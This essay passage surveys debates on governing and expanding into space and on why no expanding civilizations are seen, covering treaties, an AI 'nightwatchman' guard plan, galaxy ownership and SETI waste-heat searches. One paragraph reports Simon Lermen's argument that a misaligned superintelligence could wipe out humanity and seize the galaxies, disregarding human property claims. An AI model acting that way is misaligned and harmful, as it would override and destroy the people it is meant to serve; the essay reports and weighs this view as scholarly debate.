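A country can also withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice. Dismantling Mercury would take 31 years on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, so a government could begin the work as a party to the treaty and withdraw long before finishing. Haqq-Misra notes that most legal scholars now see the treaty as a source of customary international law, which can bind countries outside it. But customary law needs somebody to enforce it. If a colony ten light-years away broke the rules, people on Earth would not find out for ten years, and any force they sent would take at least another ten to arrive.

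Haqq-Misra doubts that new treaties will fill the gap. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have required countries to share the benefits of space resources, but no country able to launch spacecraft has ratified it. His doubt is a working hypothesis based on past negotiations, and countries with superintelligent advisers might reach a different outcome.

### Delay instead of prohibition

MacAskill recommends delaying large-scale settlement to avoid making permanent decisions in a hurry. In *How to make the future better*, he suggests that countries could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. These rules could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He thinks a new space law today could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international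 agreement, perhaps without much resistance.

He also favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. He cites Intelsat as a precedent, which built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Even a thousand-year delay would sacrifice almost nothing, but MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to wait. Widespread settlement may begin only a few years after governments realize it is close. The first country to expand within the solar system could gain so much energy that it might dominate the others without a war. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* rates early work on rules for space as potentially valuable, but describes the path to making a difference as much less clear than in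 some of its other top recommended areas.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman plan, published in August 2026, is meant to keep rules enforceable after settlers leave by sending the enforcer with them. Empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, but a message to the nearest star would take more than four years. The plan is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack.

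Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. It would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony, and to do so it might have to monitor heavy industry and the creation of other advanced AIs. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop anyone who tried to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

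The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant settlements. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda each agree to run computations that the other values. Without a trusted inspector at each end, either party could cheat for over 2 million years before the other found out.

The first nightwatchmen would have to leave no later than the first dangerous probes, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower nightwatchmen sent later. The nightwatchmen would also need to be almost perfectly reliable. By Forethought's standard, the expected number of failures across all settlements and all of the future should be far below one. With 10²² settled star systems, the chance of failure in each would have to be far below one in 10²² over its whole history.

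Forethought raises serious objections to its own plan. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress forever. Rogue settlers could find loopholes in a narrow code or rewrite one that is too easy to change. If all the nightwatchmen shared a bug, it could affect every colony at once. Many different designs would reduce that danger but increase the chance that at least one was flawed. The surveillance would also conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

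Nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, but nothing would stop a cruel society from creating suffering within its own galaxy. The plan could also be illegal under Article IV. On the strict reading that Haqq-Misra describes, interstellar missions could carry no weapons, and a guard that can overpower a whole colony would probably need some.

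If the plan worked, it would remove much of the motive for the ban that Hanson predicts, because a government that could put a trustworthy guard in every colony would have less reason to keep everyone at home. Expansion could then go ahead to every reachable galaxy. The same technology could also enforce a ban, with guards stationed only around the Sun, or keep settled galaxies as nature reserves if the code required it.

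Whether rulers allow ships to leave for other stars may depend on how reliable AI guards are. Guarding one star system is much easier than guarding 10²² of them without a failure. If AI could guard one system but not all of them, cautious rulers would have a strong reason to forbid departures. They might allow departures if AI were better.

### Who would own the galaxies

The idea of nightwatchmen also appears in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls its "Plan A" a recommendation, not a prediction. In the supplement, nightwatchmen stop colonies from sending probes to seize others' resources, which requires a prior decision about who owns what.

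The scenario distributes claims to space resources widely and lets people sell them. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* put each person's share at about one ten-billionth of the total, or two galaxies. Settlers would have to obey some universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture, although according to the supplement, even a superintelligence might need to think hard about where to draw the lines.

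*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that people who are rich when AGI arrives could buy up other people's galaxies and stay richer forever. It proposes banning sales, or at first allocating only the resources within 1,000 light-years and leaving the rest for later contests. The supplement itself suggests a staged release, distributing 10 percent of resources now, another 10 percent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. If each date were ten times as far off as the one before, the last tenth would be distributed after 10 billion years. By then, most of the galaxies would be out of reach unless someone had already settled them on behalf of their future owners.

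Rules on trade could affect how much of the universe people use. If claims to galaxies are tradable, people who don't care about distant galaxies can sell them to someone who does. A ban on sales might leave more galaxies unused. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* questions this, because even an uninterested owner could have machines mine a galaxy and send the output home. But an owner on Earth would need some other reason to use a galaxy too far away to send anything back.

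In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that many of the goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to wipe out humanity, and that expecting it to respect human property claims shows a lack of imagination. If he is right, human agreements to delay or share expansion would have no force, and the AI might take the galaxies for itself. One reply agrees that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, but defends property rights as one possible outcome if AIs keep following the specifications their developers write.

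## What the empty sky says about whether civilizations expand

Nobody has observed a post-AGI civilization deciding whether to expand, so the arguments on both sides rest on engineering estimates and guesses about motives. Other civilizations are the only possible outside evidence. If some arose billions of years ago, their behaviour would show what technological societies tend to do. Astronomers have found none. This absence limits how common expanding civilizations can be, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a civilization that does exist will expand.

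### Searching for waste heat

Starlight that a civilization collects must eventually leave as heat. A Dyson swarm near room temperature would radiate mostly in the infrared, so a galaxy full of swarms would look unusually dim in visible light and bright in the infrared.

In *Extragalactic SETI* (search for extraterrestrial intelligence), Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015) looked for galaxies with missing starlight. A disk galaxy's rotation speed predicts its brightness. Dyson swarms around its stars would block light without changing the galaxy's gravity, so a colonized galaxy would be too faint for its rotation speed. Of 1,359 disk galaxies, 11 were at least four times fainter than predicted. Four of these had doubtful distance estimates, and none of the 11 had a shape or infrared brightness that made it a strong candidate. Only about 400 of the 1,359 galaxies would have stayed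 bright enough for the catalogue after losing three-quarters of their light, so the effective sample was much smaller.

The Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies survey searched for waste heat from alien civilizations. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies observed by the infrared space telescope WISE. They modeled each galaxy as a mixture of old stars and alien heat. Real galaxies also contain warm dust, so each result is an upper limit on the alien share. No galaxy's limit exceeded 85 percent of its starlight, and 50 galaxies had limits above 50 percent. Those 50 are probably dusty galaxies that are forming many stars, though the team had not rigorously checked this. If a civilization got its energy from something other than starlight, the survey could rule out only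 supplies larger than 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

A civilization that wanted the most work from its energy would release heat at a far lower temperature. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) describes a "blackbox", a galaxy full of artificial dust that absorbs all the starlight and glows about one degree above the cosmic background. The Planck satellite, which mapped that background, would have detected such a galaxy as a bright microwave source. Nine Planck sources had roughly the right spectrum. Lacki traced eight to natural objects such as starburst galaxies and dust clouds. The ninth did not appear at an intermediate frequency where a blackbox would have been brighter.

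Two searches from 2026 looked for civilizations that use a smaller share of their galaxy's light. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, counted all of a galaxy's light in the relevant infrared bands, plus a margin for error, as possible alien heat. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, instead modelled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole across 24 wavelength bands. In tests with artificial swarm signals added to the data, they could detect swarms capturing as little as 4 to 5 percent of the light in galaxies with little star formation.

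| Search | Galaxies tested | Share of starlight captured | Upper limit on such galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zackrisson and colleagues | about 400 | at least 75% | 3%, or about 0.3% if all 11 outliers are natural |
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 | at least 85% | 1 in 33,000, by Lacki's calculation |
| Lacki | 3 million | all, released at about 3 K | 1 in 810,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | at least 21% of a Milky Way's output, at 300 K | 1 in 6,200 |
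| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 25% | 2.6% |

The limit from Huang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. As Curtis and colleagues point out, the method can set an upper bound on a galaxy's waste heat but cannot detect any. A galaxy with a huge swarm would be bright in the infrared, so it would have a high upper bound, and the calculation would leave it out of the count instead of recording a detection. At the 21 percent threshold, the calculation leaves out about 980 of the 19,617 galaxies, and the published limit in effect depends on the assumption that they are all natural.

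Radio surveys have also found no signs of alien civilizations. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one moderately large galaxy in a million emits artificial radio waves with the power of a whole galaxy.

### What the searches could have missed

Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but by a rough estimate that Lacki cites, they produce only about 3 percent of a galaxy's light. A civilization could surround all of them and still capture less light than Curtis and colleagues could reliably detect. Dim stars may also be the most attractive to a civilization, because they last far longer.

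The waste-heat searches also leave a gap in temperature. The infrared surveys covered swarms between about 100 and 600 K, and Lacki's search covered galaxies within a few kelvin of the cosmic background. At tens of kelvin, artificial structures would be hard to tell from ordinary dust. Civilizations might also gather around giant black holes, which are colder than the background and so better places to dump heat. And no waste-heat search could find a civilization that had settled a galaxy without harvesting energy from its stars.

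The searches also cover little of the reachable universe. Three million galaxies is about 0.015 percent of Ord's 20 billion. Lacki's search could detect a shrouded galaxy like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years. Light from that distance left roughly 2 billion years ago, so a civilization that started later would not appear.

The Milky Way is evidence that civilizations that cross between galaxies are not common, because they would have reached it by now if they were. Lacki cites a calculation by S. Jay Olson that limits them to fewer than roughly one per cubic gigaparsec, depending on their speed and when they arose. The reachable universe has a volume of about 540 cubic gigaparsecs, so it could still contain hundreds of them under this limit.

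### Many civilizations or a high chance of expansion

The absence of visible expanding civilizations constrains estimates of the number of civilizations multiplied by their chance of expanding. Suppose 1,000 civilizations are old enough and close enough that astronomers would have seen them if they had expanded, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so. The probability of seeing none would be about 0.004 percent. With only one such civilization, it would be 99 percent.

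Nobody knows how many neighbouring civilizations exist, so silence is poor evidence about how likely civilizations are to expand. Suppose it is equally likely that there are 1,000 of them or none. The probability of silence is then 50 percent if every civilization expands and 100 percent if none does. Even a perfect search that finds nothing would therefore only double the odds of "none expand" against "all expand". If the prior probability of having no neighbours were 90 percent, the odds would rise by just 11 percent.

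Lacki expresses the same limit with a version of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying the chances of each step towards them:

f(life) × f(intelligence) × f(technology) × f(expansion) ≲ 7 × 10⁻¹³

Each f is the fraction of cases that pass from one step to the next, starting with habitable planets. The figure assumes that signs of a galaxy-wide civilization last a million years, and it falls in proportion if they last longer. If technological species arise on nearly every habitable planet, fewer than one in a trillion of those species spreads across its galaxy, but if they arise on fewer than one habitable planet in a trillion, all of them could expand. Without better information, Lacki suggests splitting the improbability evenly between the steps before technology and the step after it, but admits that the result depends on how the steps are grouped.

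Humanity's existence does not show that the earlier steps are easy. Barlow (2012) observes in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* that even if civilizations arose in only one galaxy in a billion, their members would still find themselves in a galaxy that had one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord have argued that the biological uncertainties alone make it plausible that humanity is alone in the observable universe. If it is, we don't need to suppose that aliens choose not to expand to explain the empty sky, and we have to judge whether civilizations expand on other evidence.

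### Dangerous replicators and unsettled gaps

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) recounts the debate among SETI scholars since the 1970s over whether technological species would inevitably spread. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler calculated that probes from a single species could cross the Milky Way in about 650,000 years. Since no probes seem to be here, they concluded that no other such species exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that long-lived civilizations must have low population growth and would therefore spread slowly. They also thought the urge to colonize would last less than 3 million years.

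Sagan and Newman also argued that no wise civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated probe might turn on its makers or consume the galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers the danger small. Reaching every star in the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Engineers could also add checks that stop faulty copies from working.

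Wiley's comparison is less reassuring for an intergalactic project. If a person's lifetime cancer risk is one in three, and the risk of a runaway replicator in each galaxy is a hundred-thousandth of that, about 67,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would still produce one. Preventing this would require safeguards far better than the body's defenses against cancer.

Mutation might instead slow the probes down, if some of them began to eat the others. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, tested this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey:

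dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants. The originals multiply at rate α, lose members to the mutants at a rate set by β, and turn into mutants at rate B. The mutants multiply by eating originals (δ) and by building copies from raw material (A), and they break down at rate γ. An earlier model left out A, so the mutants starved when prey ran short and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. If A is larger than γ, the mutants can multiply without prey. They then drive the originals to extinction and spread about as fast as the originals would have. Mutation therefore would not explain why the galaxy's resources seem to be unused, though it would change who uses them.

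Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues set motives aside and asked whether a settled galaxy could still contain empty regions. In their model, probes have a limited range and only a fraction f of star systems are suitable. Near the Sun, the number of suitable systems within range is roughly

η = 2.3 f (d / 10 light-years)³

where d is the range. If a tenth of systems are suitable and probes can travel 10 light-years, η is only 0.23, so most settlements have to wait for the motion of the stars to bring a target closer. Even so, the galaxy can fill up in less than its present age on conservative assumptions. Lasting gaps appear when settlements also die out. Chance clusters of good systems then stay inhabited while large regions around them remain empty, and Earth could be in one of those regions. Visitors might even have settled Earth long ago and left no trace that geologists have found.

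The share of systems that are empty depends on how long settlements last. In a simple model that ignores distance, each settlement survives for L years and founds another every T years when empty systems are plentiful. The occupied fraction then settles at 1 − T/L. If T is 10,000 years and L is 20,000, half the systems are empty. If L is a million years, only 1 percent are. Self-repairing machines that can live off any asteroid would last a long time and occupy nearly every system, so this explanation suits fragile biological colonies better than post-AGI ones.

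Explanations based on motive have a different weakness. They assume that every settlement of every species permanently loses interest in expanding, which Wright and others call the "monocultural fallacy". This objection resembles the argument that one willing faction is enough for a civilization to expand, but it is stronger because species that have never met cannot copy one another's culture or obey one government. They could still behave alike if they all discovered the same good reason not to expand.

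Exploration also need not use many resources. Barlow describes probes that fly 100 light-years at a time at 1 percent of light speed. They spend 1,000 years building the next generation at each stop and explore the whole galaxy in about 10 million years. They would use at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system where they build more probes. The colonies nearest Earth would ask every century whether to continue, and the project would shut down if nobody answered for 1,000 years.

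### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that old civilizations may already exist but be saving their resources until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals in hot, dry seasons.

The claimed benefit is the one Ord described, taken to its limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer releases heat. The cosmic background is now at 2.7 K. As space expands, it will cool towards a floor of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the temperature that dark energy gives to empty space. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could now. The wait would be about 1.2 trillion years, because the scale of space has to double about 100 times, at one doubling every 12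 billion years.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that this calculation assumes computers can get rid of entropy (disorder) only by sending it to the cosmic background. A computer can also transfer its disorder to one of the many systems in today's universe that are far from their maximum entropy, using up one bit of that system's order for each bit erased. This ratio is the same at any temperature, so waiting does not improve it.

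If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, a civilization has no such reason to sit idle. Even if they are wrong, aestivation is a poor explanation for why the sky looks untouched. While a civilization waits, stars burn fuel it would want to save, and distant galaxies move out of reach. It would do better to expand early, put out or dismantle the stars, and then wait. Astronomers might notice the dark region this left.

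### Too early to see the expanders

In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors published the "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilizations are common but humanity arose too early to see them. The model assumes that life must pass several very unlikely "hard steps" to reach human level. With n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Planets around small stars may last trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear long after today, and humanity looks surprisingly early.

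The proposed explanation is a deadline. Loud, or grabby, civilizations spread quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Latecomers never get a chance, so any young civilization will find itself early. The model has three parameters:

- the number of hard steps, which the team estimated from the history of life on Earth
- the rate at which loud civilizations appear, which follows from treating humanity's date as typical of their starting dates
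- their expansion speed, which must be high because nobody has seen them

The faster a civilization expands, the less time we have to see it before it arrives. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilization that starts a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. A frontier moving at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after that first light, while one moving at 99 percent of light speed arrives only about 10 million years after it.

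Hanson's team estimated that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is only 0.15 percent of the 20 billion within reach. On this model, a civilization from Earth could expand as fast as physics allows and still not use most reachable resources, because others would take them first.

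The model also connects loud civilizations to quiet ones, which don't expand or can't be seen from afar. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilization in the history of the Milky Way only if the chance of a quiet civilization turning loud is below about one in 10,000. A higher chance would mean humanity is probably the first civilization in its galaxy.

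These estimates depend on humanity being early. The puzzle of our early arrival mostly disappears if there were only one or two hard steps and planets stay suitable for less than about 50 billion years, for example because small stars make poor hosts for life. Some philosophers would also object to treating humanity as a typical draw from all civilizations. The model assumes that some civilizations expand, so it is not independent evidence that they do. It shows only that an empty sky is compatible with civilizations already spreading through the universe.

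### Expansion that nobody would notice

The grabby aliens model relies on expanding civilizations being easy to see. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that AI-run expansion might not be. A civilization could protect its knowledge and its species' genomes by sending small robotic archives to other stars. A 10 kg probe moving at 1 percent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in less than a day. Such probes would lie dormant for long periods, make few copies of themselves and give off little heat.

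Ivliev responds to the astronomer Sergei Popov, who suggested in 2026 that rational AI advisers would talk civilizations out of galactic expansion if its main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks backups are worth having whenever pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the backup programme. Since probes are cheap, even a small p would be enough.

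The desire for insurance explains the first few backups much better than a galaxy full of them. Once a thousand backups exist in separate star systems, another adds almost no safety. A civilization that wanted only insurance would stop early, while one that wanted more computation or more people would have to use energy on a scale that produces detectable waste heat. Quiet expansion can therefore explain why no galaxy glows with waste heat only if every expanding civilization stops at insurance.

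One civilization could spread probes across the Milky Way within about 10 million years, so if old AI-run civilizations had arisen nearby, some of their probes should probably be in the Solar System. Ivliev infers that such civilizations probably never arose within reach, but recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small artefacts. Finding one would show that someone had crossed interstellar space to the Solar System and left nearly all of the Sun's energy and the planets' material unused.
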